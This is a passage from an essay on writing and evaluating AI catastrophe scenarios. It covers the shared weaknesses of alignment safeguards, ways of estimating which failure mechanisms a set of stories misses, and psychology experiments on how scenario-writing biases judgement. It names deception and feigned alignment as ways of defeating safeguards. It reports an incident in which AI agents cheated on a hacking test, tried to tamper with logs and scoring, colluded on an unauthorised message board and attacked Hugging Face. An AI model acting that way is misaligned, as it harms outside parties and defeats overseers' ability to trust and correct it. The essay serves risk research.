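The three cheap techniques share five weaknesses, so using all of them adds little protection over using one. Debate and representation engineering are a better combination. According to the table, only dangerous generalisation clearly defeats both. Nobody knows whether debate would be affordable or whether the two would work together. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses, but developers in a race are unlikely to pay for them, though Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects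 might.

A weak safeguard can be worth adding if it fails for different reasons than the others. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and half of those failures come from one cause, such as early deception, that defeats all three. They then fail together about 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% if they were independent. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would leave that rate at about 5%, while adding one that fails 40% of the time for unrelated reasons would reduce it to about 2%.

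The authors judged each entry in the table from how the technique works and from earlier research, and some entries have little direct evidence. For example, they didn't know whether the models that misbehaved after training on insecure code had learned from AI ratings. They marked AI ratings as vulnerable because they work much like human ratings.

The table and the text also disagree in places. The table doesn't count deception and collusion as weaknesses of iterated amplification, but Dung and Mai warn of both in the text. Counting them would raise the method's weaknesses from two to four. The text lists sudden or extreme capability as a weakness of Scientist AI, but the table has a question mark for it. A yes-or-no table also can't show how likely a condition is. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they leave out monitoring, safety tests and rules for deployment.

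Even so, the table shows that pretending to be aligned, a central step in Cotra's story and several others, may also defeat all three of the cheap techniques. Developers who notice the pretence could change course, but noticing it is getting harder. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do.

Limits on an AI's permissions add some variety to the safeguards, because they can hold even when the AI is lying about its aims. But competitive pressure could undermine both these limits and the expensive alignment techniques. Both make AI less useful or more costly, so a company under enough pressure might abandon them at the same time. Reducing competition is therefore more valuable than its role in any one story suggests.

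### Measures that help in one story and hurt in another

Tighter security at AI companies would help in *AI 2027* by stopping China from stealing a model. But the vote on whether to slow down follows a leak, and security strict enough to stop the theft might have stopped the leak too. The company would then have faced less pressure to reconsider.

Publishing research helps outsiders notice a dangerous project or a company hiding bad results, but it also helps anyone who wants to build a dangerous system. *AI 2040: Plan A* relies on publishing AI research, and some of its readers raised this objection.

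Suppose theft and misuse account for 0.40 of the risk and hidden wrongdoing inside companies for 0.20. If strict security halves the first and raises the second by half, it removes 0.20 and adds 0.10, so the total falls by 0.10. If the two shares are swapped, the same measure raises the total by 0.10. Few people are sure which share is larger, so a group should look for a version of the measure that does less harm in stories about hidden wrongdoing. For example, a company could closely guard its models and its most dangerous methods while giving independent auditors its test results and protecting employees who report problems.

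That compromise isn't always available. Critch and Tsimerman offer no solutions, partly because they think most would require choosing how to balance security and liberty. Whoever holds the power to prevent extinction might misuse it. In one of their stories, mass surveillance might catch a small group that sets out to kill everyone with the help of AI assistants, but in Kasirzadeh's scenario it helps cause the collapse.

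Even repairing faults can do harm. If small fixes aren't enough to align AI, they may only remove the warnings, as in Cappelen and colleagues' example of the city that escapes disaster. Developers can reduce this danger by publishing a record of what they repaired, so that people can still see the warnings.

Alignment helps in stories about AI takeover but could make things worse in stories about people seizing power. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggests dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment and thinking about misaligned coalitions of humans and AIs. A group that follows this advice would check whether each measure makes it harder for any such coalition to take control. Requiring several people to approve an AI's most powerful permissions would pass this test because it restrains both the AI and its owner, while training an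 AI to obey one person perfectly would fail it.

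## How to tell whether a set of stories covers the possibilities

A group can check an intervention against every story in its set and still miss the one in which the intervention does the most harm, because nobody has written that story. To find out how much is missing, the group first has to decide what the set should cover.

Covering every outcome means that any way the future could turn out falls under one of the group's headings. Covering every mechanism means listing every kind of event that could lead to an AI catastrophe, such as the theft of a model or a system that deceives its developers. A group could also aim to cover most of the probability, so that a catastrophe, if one happens, will probably follow a route the group has studied. A set's coverage is the share of the probability that falls on stories or mechanisms already in it, and the residual is the share left for routes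 nobody has written down.

It is easy to write stories that cover every outcome, but probably impossible to cover every mechanism. A few well-chosen stories might cover most of the probability.

### Complete lists that don't help

Researchers who test self-driving cars try to collect every kind of traffic situation a car might meet. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) points out that two categories, motorway driving and all other driving, are enough for a perfect score on one measure of coverage. The two categories include every journey, but they don't help anyone decide what to test. Critch and Tsimerman's five pathways to extinction have a similar weakness as a checklist. They leave very little out because they cover both intended and unintended killing, but they put every accident under the same heading.

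The driving researchers also separate the question of whether the recorded data contain everything relevant about the roads the car will use from the question of whether the scenarios describe everything relevant in the data. When Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works for the *Loss of Control Playbook*, they were addressing something closer to the second question. A review like theirs could capture every mechanism in the literature and still miss mechanisms that the literature doesn't cover.

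*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) addresses this problem for nuclear reactors. It defines a risk as a set of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. Critics of an earlier reactor study had objected that the list of possible scenarios is infinite, so any analysis is incomplete and nobody should trust it. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list was incomplete. But whatever society did instead of building reactors would have unlisted dangers too, so incompleteness alone is no reason to prefer one choice to another. The same applies to the choice between slowing AI down and carrying on.

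Their remedy was to add an "other" category for every scenario nobody had thought of, which makes the list logically complete. They admitted that this looks like a trick, but thought it turned an emotional question into one people could try to answer, which is how much probability "other" should get. The evidence always includes the fact that nothing in that category has happened yet, because anything that had happened would already be on the list.

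Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose an analyst thinks the yearly chance of an unlisted accident is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. The chance of twenty years without one is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, if the yearly chance is 10%, and 0.99²⁰, or 82%, if it is 1%. After twenty such years, the analyst should lower the probability of the 10% figure from 50% to about 13%.

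This works for reactors if future years of operation will be much like past ones. Most AI failure stories need systems more capable than any built so far, so the record to date would look the same whether there were two undiscovered routes to catastrophe or two hundred. And if an unlisted route led to extinction, nobody would be left to revise the estimate. For AI, estimating the residual therefore depends mostly on a kind of judgement that people seem to be bad at.

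### The car that won't start

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments on whether people notice what a list leaves out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how they showed college students fault trees of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree, which 93 students saw, had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus one for all other problems. Another 29 students saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused.

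If the students had noticed the missing branches, they would have moved those branches' share to "other". The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Who saw the pruned tree | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
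| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

In the first row, only about a sixth of the missing share went to "other". Most of the rest went to the branches still listed, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. This happened even though everyone had been warned in the instructions that the listed categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

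Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while the students moved 16% on the same tree. The study had only 29 mechanics, but a later one, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust enough.

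A second experiment with the car produced the same effect, and people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start. A short set of stories could therefore hide some of the routes to catastrophe and also make catastrophe itself seem less likely.

Slovic and colleagues attributed the results to availability, the tendency to judge things as likely when they come easily to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this against two other explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. One was that people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and the other was that they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes.

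*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) offers a simpler explanation. People may start by dividing the probability equally among the headings they see, then adjust too little for what they know. An equal share is 14% with seven headings and 25% with four. The probability assigned to "Other" would then rise on a pruned tree because there are fewer headings, even if nobody noticed that anything was missing.

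The car experiment may not have had a large modern replication, but related studies of this explanation have. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four earlier studies with 603 Americans. In one version of a question, people judge the chance that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities. In another, they judge the chance that the week's hottest day will be Sunday, which suggests seven. Ding and Feldman mostly confirmed that the wording changes the answers, but the effects were weaker than in the original studies, and they found no consistent effect when people chose between options instead of giving a probability.

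So the residual a group writes down may depend partly on how many headings are on its list. The group could repeat the car experiment with its own list, giving some outsiders all the mechanisms and others only half of them. If "other" rises by only a third of what it should, the outsiders are probably underestimating the real residual too.

### Counting what appears only once

Statisticians can estimate how likely the next story is to bring a new mechanism without asking anyone for a probability. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of mechanisms that appear in exactly one story by the total number of stories. If a group has 40 stories, each with one main mechanism, and six of the mechanisms appear in only one story, the estimate is 6/40, or 15%. The reasoning is that if you removed each story in turn, the other 39 would contain its mechanism in 34 cases and lack it in six.

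A different formula, Chao1, estimates how many mechanisms are still missing. It also uses the number that appear exactly twice. If four mechanisms appear twice, the estimate is (39/40) × 6²/(2 × 4), or a little over four.

Ecologists use these methods to estimate how many species a survey has missed. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied them to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of partly random inputs. He ran a fuzzer for a week on a widely used library for reading images, and counted each path that an input could take through the code as a species.

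| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken by exactly one input | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Estimated share of all paths already found | 77.6% | 97.9% |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

Someone who looked only at the last row might have stopped after 12 hours, with a lot still to find, and continued after 24, with much less left. Böhme found that the time since the last discovery could change by a factor of thousands within a minute. A group that stops writing stories because nobody has had a new idea for a month is using much the same signal.

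No input crashed the library during the week. A crash would have counted as a new discovery, so the chance that the next input causes a crash is at most the chance that it reveals anything new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends using the estimate this way to judge how much risk remains after testing.

The estimates weren't perfect, even with more than 100 million inputs. After a day the fuzzer had found roughly 5,100 paths, and the estimated coverage of 97.9% implied a total of about 5,200. By the end of the week it had found 5,392. One possible reason is that the fuzzer's earlier discoveries influence what it tries next, so it doesn't sample at random. Böhme also warns that his figures apply only to inputs the fuzzer could generate from its starting files. Similarly, an estimate from 40 stories applies only to the kinds of stories those writers would produce.

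### Comparing two teams' lists

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many of the next catch have marks. For failure stories, two teams would work separately and then compare their lists of mechanisms.

Suppose one team lists 20 mechanisms and the other lists 15, with 10 in common. The second team has found half of the first team's mechanisms. If it has also found half of all mechanisms, there are 30 in total. Together, the teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, so about five are missing.

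This assumes that appearing on one list makes a mechanism no more likely to appear on the other. That is unlikely to hold for two teams of AI safety researchers, who have probably all read Bostrom and Christiano. Suppose their shared reading gives them 14 mechanisms in common instead of 10. The estimated total is then 20 × 15/14, or about 21, and the teams have already listed 21 between them. The list looks complete because the teams tend to miss the same mechanisms. Even if the teams have read different books, the estimate will be too low if some mechanisms are harder for anyone to think of.

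Shared reading biases the Good-Turing estimate in the same direction. If colleagues retell three of the six one-off stories, the group has 43 stories and only three mechanisms that appear once. The estimated chance of a new mechanism falls from 15% to 7%, even though the retellings add no new information. The lower figure may be accurate for the next story by the same people, but it is too low for a writer with a different background.

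Writers who try to be different bias both estimates the other way. If the two teams agree that one will cover misuse and the other AI takeover, they might have only five mechanisms in common, and the estimated total doubles to 60. The problem is worse for the Good-Turing estimate, because the stories in a set are supposed to differ. If the group throws out every story that repeats a mechanism, each remaining mechanism appears only once, and the estimated chance of finding a new one is 100%, however thorough the search has been. The group should therefore count mechanisms before it removes the repeats, which is another reason to keep a record of rejected sketches.

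### What counts as one mechanism

Both estimates also depend on how finely the group divides its mechanisms. If it splits "deception" into deceiving raters, deceiving auditors and deceiving other AI systems, more mechanisms will appear only once, and the set will look less complete.

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to sort short stretches of traffic from drone recordings of German motorways into categories. They then assumed there was one more category that nobody had seen, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and calculated how many recorded scenarios they would need to be 95% sure of having seen every category, including that one.

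With 64 categories the answer was 3,853 scenarios, with 128 it was 29,986, and with 253 it was 35,773. The researchers had trained the network on 9,841 scenarios, so by this test the same recordings are complete with 64 categories but far from complete with 128. The figures are approximate because exact ones would have needed far more simulations than the researchers could run.

Finer categories require more data because some of them are very rare. When Roßberg and colleagues gave the unseen category a probability of 1 in 100,000, they needed about 300,000 scenarios regardless of the number of categories, because the unseen category was the hardest to find. They didn't find a reliable way to choose the number of categories. For failure stories, there is at least a practical test, which is to put two mechanisms in the same category if one intervention could stop both. A group should agree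 on this rule before counting, because otherwise it can adjust the categories to make the set look as complete as it likes.

A similar calculation shows that with 40 stories, even from independent writers, the group could be 95% sure of having seen a mechanism only if it appears in at least 7% of the stories such writers produce.

### How often people tell a story

Even a perfect estimate of how many mechanisms are missing wouldn't give the residual. The chance that the next story has a new mechanism depends on what writers think of, so it doesn't measure how much real-world risk the missing mechanisms carry. The 15% of stories whose mechanisms appear in no other story might represent 1% of the risk or most of it.

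People tell stories about some dangers more often than the risk warrants. Slovic and colleagues describe a comparison of two American newspapers with public health statistics. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers printed more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. Writers of AI failure stories may also prefer sudden events. A slow loss of human influence over the economy is hard to make interesting, so it could be rare in a set of stories even if it is one of the more likely failures.

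Fuzzing has this problem too, because an attacker may look for the very path that random inputs almost never reach. In stories with a power-seeking AI, the AI likewise searches for routes people haven't thought of, so rare mechanisms are more dangerous than their frequency suggests.

### Comparing the stories with a real incident

Real events can show whether a set of stories has left something out. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published an investigation in August. According to the report's opening, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Cotra had written the story about Alex, and Greenblatt had described "Hackistan" and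 its neighbours a few months earlier.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents were taking a test of hacking ability in about 1,200 separate sandboxes. Within four hours they found a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent several days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs. They coordinated on an unauthorised message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

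A fair comparison needs stories from before July 2026. The table uses Christiano's 2021 story, Cotra's story about Alex, the *Loss of Control Playbook* scenarios whose cost Stix and colleagues estimated, and Greenblatt's five conditions.

| What happened | Closest earlier story | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cheated on a test | "Hackistan", where AIs cheat blatantly and people can't stop it | Very little |
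| Agents tried to tamper with logs so that the cheating would count | Christiano's story, in which machines seize the sensors and replace the data | In the story this comes after years of growing dependence on the machines |
| Agents that were meant to be isolated worked together | Christiano's story, in which a factory colludes with its auditors | Nobody in the story had tried to keep the two apart |
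| Agents attacked an outside company to learn how the test worked | The *Playbook* scenario in which an AI steals about $3 billion | The agents wanted a better score, not money |
| Many agents stayed out of the attack, and at least one refused to take part | No close match | The AIs in Christiano's story, once they turn, act together |

Most of the mechanisms were already in the set, but in separate stories. None of the stories has a large group of AIs attacking a company unrelated to their task to improve their test scores. Whether the set missed the incident or mostly covered it therefore depends on whether whole stories or mechanisms are compared. Mechanisms matter more for choosing interventions, because a measure that keeps agents from communicating would have helped whatever they were communicating about. But the combination matters for deciding who needs protection, since Hugging Face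 wasn't running the test. Morphological analysis is better than free writing at finding such combinations.

A set of stories can also leave out AIs that refuse to go along with the others. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted people to remember and honour the agents that behaved well. If misaligned AIs always act together in the stories, the set will miss any measure that relies on some of them reporting the others.

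The comparison also tends to favor the stories, because someone who already knows what happened can find a resemblance in almost any story. Choosing different features to compare would also have given a different result. In a stricter test, the group would write down its mechanisms in advance, and then somebody who hasn't read the stories would describe the incident. The test would also count the events that the stories led people to expect but that didn't happen. The incident ended well short of catastrophe, so it can test only the early steps of a story.

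Even the facts took some time to establish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI first said the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Another reader complained that OpenAI had set extremely restrictive access terms. The report states, however, that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from some exceptions that it marks.

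One incident is a small sample, but The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens across the major AI companies. It also reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst. A group could use such a log to make a Good-Turing estimate of how likely the next incident is to involve a new mechanism. If the log had 50 incidents and 10 mechanisms that appeared only once, that chance would be about 20%. Using real incidents avoids the bias that comes from writers having read the same books. The log would still leave out incidents that nobody detected and anything that only more capable systems could do.

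### When to stop writing

A group should decide before it starts how it will know when to stop writing stories. One option is to commission 20 stories from people outside the group, ideally with different training and different reading. If none of the stories contains a new mechanism, the group can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of stories from such people would contain one. Lowering that figure to 5% would take about 60 stories, again with no new mechanism. These figures are too optimistic if the group keeps commissioning batches until one brings nothing new.

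A group can also check its stories for the kinds of omission that experts have made before. Slovic and colleagues list several, including human error, slow cumulative damage and the way people respond to safety measures. For example, dams and levees make people feel safe enough to build on flood plains, so floods become rarer but cost more on average. The list also includes common-cause failures, such as the fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. The group could keep writing until it has at least one story for each item on the list.

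The most useful rule may be to stop writing stories when more of them are unlikely to change what the group does. In the earlier example of five invented stories, work on the shared step A removed 0.14 of the risk and the fix for Story 1 removed 0.18, on the assumption that the five stories covered all the risk. Suppose that a share r of the risk comes from routes not in the stories, that work on A helps as much there as it does in the stories, and that the fix for Story 1 doesn't help there at all. Wentworth's argument about unlisted plans gives some support for the assumption about A. Work on A still removes 0.14 of the risk, but the fix now removes only 0.18 × (1 − r), so work on A is the better choice once r is above about 22%.

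The researchers surveyed in 2020 gave "other" a median of 20%. That is too close to 22% to settle the choice, especially since an equal split among the six options would have given 17%. This group should keep writing stories, or look for work that does well whether the residual is above or below 22%. If the choice would change only when the residual reached 80%, the group could reasonably stop.

| Rule for stopping | What it can show | What it can't show |
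|---|---|---|
| A fixed batch of stories from outsiders contains no new mechanism | Similar writers would rarely add one | How much of the risk the missing mechanisms carry |
| Two independent teams' lists overlap almost completely | The teams have little left to teach each other | Whether they share a blind spot |
| The set includes every kind of omission on a checklist | The group has avoided some known mistakes | Whether it has made a new one |
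| No plausible residual would change the choice of work | The set is good enough for this decision | Whether it is good enough for the next one |
| The money or time runs out | How much effort went into the search | Anything about coverage |

Whichever rule it uses, the group should reopen the set when an incident involves something new. After July 2026, that would mean writing at least one story in which some AIs refuse to go along with the others, and working out whether anybody would hear from them in time.

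## How writing stories changes the writer's judgement

A group that has finished its stories still has to put probabilities on them, and by then its members have spent months imagining catastrophes in detail. The AI Futures Project has warned that this can anchor people on one path. Psychologists have studied the problem for decades, mostly by asking students about events such as floods, wars and football games. Their results support the warning and suggest some easy ways to reduce the effect.

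### Detail makes a story more convincing

Every detail a writer adds makes a story less probable, or leaves its probability unchanged, because more things have to be true at once. In symbols, P(A and B) can't exceed P(B). Someone who rates the more detailed version as more likely commits the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, looked for this error in forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 Canadian students about the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The rest estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing a flood that deadly. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together.

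Professionals did no better. That July, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them working analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their estimates averaged 0.14%. Others estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and their estimates averaged 0.47%.

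No forecaster saw both versions, so nobody could have taken the plain version to mean a suspension without an invasion, as the forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out. But for the same reason, no individual contradicted themselves, and the experiment can't show which average was further from the truth. The forecasters who read the plain version may not have thought of Poland. If so, the detailed version reminded people of a real route to a suspension, as a failure story is meant to do, and the lower estimate was the less accurate one.

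A motive has a similar effect. In another experiment, 171 students read about a convicted smuggler under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the option added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% ranked it higher, even though he could have killed the employee for other reasons. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive raises people's estimate of an event's probability when it is reasonable, fairly likely and not something they would have thought of themselves. Bostrom's treacherous turn has this kind of motive, since good behaviour serves the AI's aims while it is weak. The motive makes the story much easier to believe, but it rules out every version in which the AI behaves well for some other reason.

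Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but objected to using them as the main way to judge probability. Besides the conjunction fallacy, they warned that scenarios make an outcome that depends on a chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. Someone who has written only *AI 2040: Plan A* could therefore be too confident in the plan, and writing several stories in which it fails might help.

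Simple changes to a question can prevent many of these errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher figure for the combination than for heart attacks alone. That fell to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, and to 25% when the question was about 100 men instead of a percentage. With both changes it fell to 11%. Rewording helped much less when students judged the personality of one imaginary woman instead of proportions of a real population. Judging the chance of AI catastrophe is probably more like judging the imaginary woman, because there is no population of worlds to count.

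### Explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Writers also have to explain how each event happens, and this alone can change what they believe. Koehler's review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. Koehler argued that they temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. While they do this, they look for different evidence, interpret the evidence they have as more favourable to the possibility, and neglect the alternatives.

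*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) demonstrated the effect with 307 students. Everyone read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, who had each made two risky choices and two cautious ones on a test, so the material showed no link between risk-taking and success. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, and others why they might make worse ones.

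Afterwards, the students estimated the correlation between risk-taking and success, where 1 is a perfect positive link and −1 a perfect negative one. Students who had explained nothing averaged 0.32, presumably because firefighting sounds like a job for risk-takers. Those who had spent a few minutes writing an explanation of a positive link averaged 0.65, and those who had explained a negative link averaged −0.17, so the writing changed even the direction of the link they believed in.

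According to Hirt and Markman, the dominant explanation is availability, meaning that reasons for the outcome people have just explained come to mind more easily than reasons for any other. Someone who has spent most of a year on one scenario must recall its events very easily. In an earlier experiment that Hirt and Markman cite, people were still more confident in a theory a week after explaining it.

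### A second story helps if it is plausible

In the same firefighter experiment, some students explained one relationship and then a different one. Their average estimates were between 0.26 and 0.33, almost the same as those of students who had explained nothing. This was true whether they next explained the opposite relationship or why risk-taking was irrelevant.

Hirt and Markman then gave 548 students information about an upcoming game between two invented high school football teams. Explaining a convincing win for one team made students favour that team. Explaining a close win for the same team as well removed most of this bias for one of the teams, but only about half of it for the other, compared with students who had explained nothing. Students still mainly remembered facts that favoured the team whose wins they had explained. These results suggest that writing even Critch's three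 versions of the Production Web, which all end the same way, could make a writer less sure of that ending.

The last experiment used a real contest. In May and June 1993, 115 baseball fans read about the seven teams in one division and estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would finish first.

| What the fans explained first | Average chance they gave the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
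| A win for the Expos | 69% |
| A win for the Expos, then one for the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| A win for the Expos, then one for the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| A win for the Expos, then one for another team they chose | 45% |
| A win for the Expos, then one for the Florida Marlins | 64% |

The Marlins were in their first season, and hardly anyone thought they could win. Explaining how they might win barely helped. Hirt and Markman attribute the difference to the simulation heuristic, in which people judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can imagine events leading to it. They think a plausible alternative makes people imagine further possibilities, while an implausible one reassures them that they were right. A group that adds an implausible story for variety may therefore become more attached to the canonical one.

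Correcting the bias only returned people's estimates to where they had started, which may already have been too high. Fans who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance, yet on average they predicted that Philadelphia would finish slightly higher. If Philadelphia's chance was at least as high, the other five teams had 8% or less between them. Asking about only one team may have been enough to inflate the estimate of its chances.

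### When alternatives are hard to find

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) tested whether listing more alternatives does more to reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. In the study, 56 students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some learned who had supposedly won, then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won.

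Students who didn't know the outcome gave the side they were asked about a 55% chance. Students who listed two ways for the losing side to win gave that side 45%, not a statistically significant difference. Those who tried to list ten gave it only 24%, even though they thought of nearly seven on average. They apparently took the difficulty of finding more as a sign that there weren't many.

A second experiment, with 79 students, asked about the actual winner instead. Students who didn't know the outcome gave that side a 48% chance of winning. Knowing the outcome raised this to 58%, and trying to list ten alternatives raised it to 68%. Students who listed two gave 54%, which is too close to the other figures to show that listing two helped. The experiment is therefore better evidence that trying to list many alternatives backfires than that listing a few helps.

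The same laboratory has repeated the result. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who contracted their brow muscles, as in a frown of effort, while considering alternatives rated a known outcome as more likely. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, which used a college football game and the 2000 US presidential election, people were asked for either four or twelve alternatives. Asking for twelve again increased the bias, except among people who blamed the difficulty of the task on their own lack of knowledge, whose bias tended to fall.

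Someone trying to write a tenth failure story will probably find it hard too, and may conclude that there are few ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, when they may only be tired or know little about, say, power grids. These experiments were about past events with known outcomes, so the effect may not be as large for forecasts. But a team can easily avoid the risk by asking five people for two stories each.

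### What happened in scenario workshops

Researchers have also tested scenarios on people with real decisions to make. For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues ran three workshops for American transport agencies planning roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The experts included company heads and government planners. Each expert spent the morning in a group that considered a single scenario and the afternoon comparing results from all the scenarios. They looked for investments useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none, which is close to the definition of a robust intervention.

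At an ocean port, the experts changed about 70% of their judgements over the day, but their average confidence stayed at 81%. Two earlier experiments on students had opposite results. Business students became less confident after using scenarios, while psychology students became more confident in their 50-year forecasts than a control group did.

The morning session also shifted opinions towards whatever suited the assigned scenario. When experts changed their minds about an investment their group had judged useful, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgements. When the group had judged it wasteful, they became less favourable 69% of the time, compared with 53% overall. Each expert's own vote counted towards the group's verdict, so these figures partly reflect experts agreeing with their own votes. Still, the shift fits the laboratory results,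 and the researchers had assigned people to scenarios at random.

Experts at a federal agency became more willing to keep their options open after seeing several scenarios. The share of recommendations to commit to specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for a more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. These 351 recommendations came from only 27 people, and the questionnaire identified which options were more flexible. None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice, so a day of discussion without any scenarios might have had the same effect.

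### A longer list can raise the total

Even a group that avoids favouring one story may overestimate the total probability of failure. According to Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people judge the probability of an event as it is described, so they can give different probabilities for the same event when the description changes. For example, death from "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" tends to seem more likely than death from "natural causes", although both mean the same thing. Psychologists call splitting a description in this way "unpacking".

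The theory treats a judgement as a comparison between the support (the strength of evidence that comes to mind) for a hypothesis and the support for its alternative:

judged probability = support for the hypothesis ÷ (support for the hypothesis + support for the alternative)

Suppose someone's support for "AI causes a catastrophe" is 2 and their support for "it doesn't" is 8, so they put the risk at 20%. They then read five failure stories, which together raise their support for catastrophe to 4. If their support for "it doesn't" stays at 8, they will put the risk at about 33%. These numbers are invented, but the theory predicts that the estimate will rise.

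| How the question describes the future | Support for catastrophe | Support for survival | Judged risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One heading for each | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Five failure stories, one heading for survival | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| One heading for catastrophe, several survival stories | 2 | 12 | 14% |
| Stories on both sides | 4 | 12 | 25% |

The risk is the same in every row. The same reader could therefore reach quite different estimates from Soares's long list of things that must go right and from Cappelen and colleagues' four ways to survive, before either side offers any evidence.

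Adding up separate estimates causes a related problem. People compare each story with a vague "everything else", so they tend to give the story too much probability. Tversky and Koehler found that the probabilities people give the parts usually add up to more than the probability they give the whole. This is a psychological reason to expect the error TFD described, in which small overestimates of many routes add up.

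A rise in the estimate isn't always a mistake, though. In the fault-tree experiments, people who saw a shortened list assigned too little probability to the missing causes, so a longer list would have improved their answers. The theory predicts that a list will change people's estimates, but it doesn't specify how long the list should be.

Longer lists do not always raise estimates. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found in six studies that spelling out the parts of an event can often make it seem less likely, especially when people already had those parts in mind. The extra detail makes the event harder to take in, and people take that difficulty as a sign that it is unlikely. If this applies to failure stories, a list of well-known takeover scenarios might raise a newcomer's estimate and lower a researcher's.

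### From baseball to AI

None of these experiments was about AI. Most participants were students who spent minutes on a question they had no stake in, and many judged things they understood fairly well, such as sport. People who know more about a subject seem harder to sway. Among the fans who explained only an Expos win, those who knew more about baseball gave the Expos a lower chance. In the transport workshops, experts who had been certain of a judgement changed it about half as often as the rest.

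AI researchers know a lot about AI, but few are certain about catastrophe, and respondents to the 2020 survey had little confidence in their answers. That probably makes them easier to influence than the most confident transport planners. But Kokotajlo's forecast moved to a later date while he worked on *AI 2027*, so writing a story doesn't always commit the writer to it.

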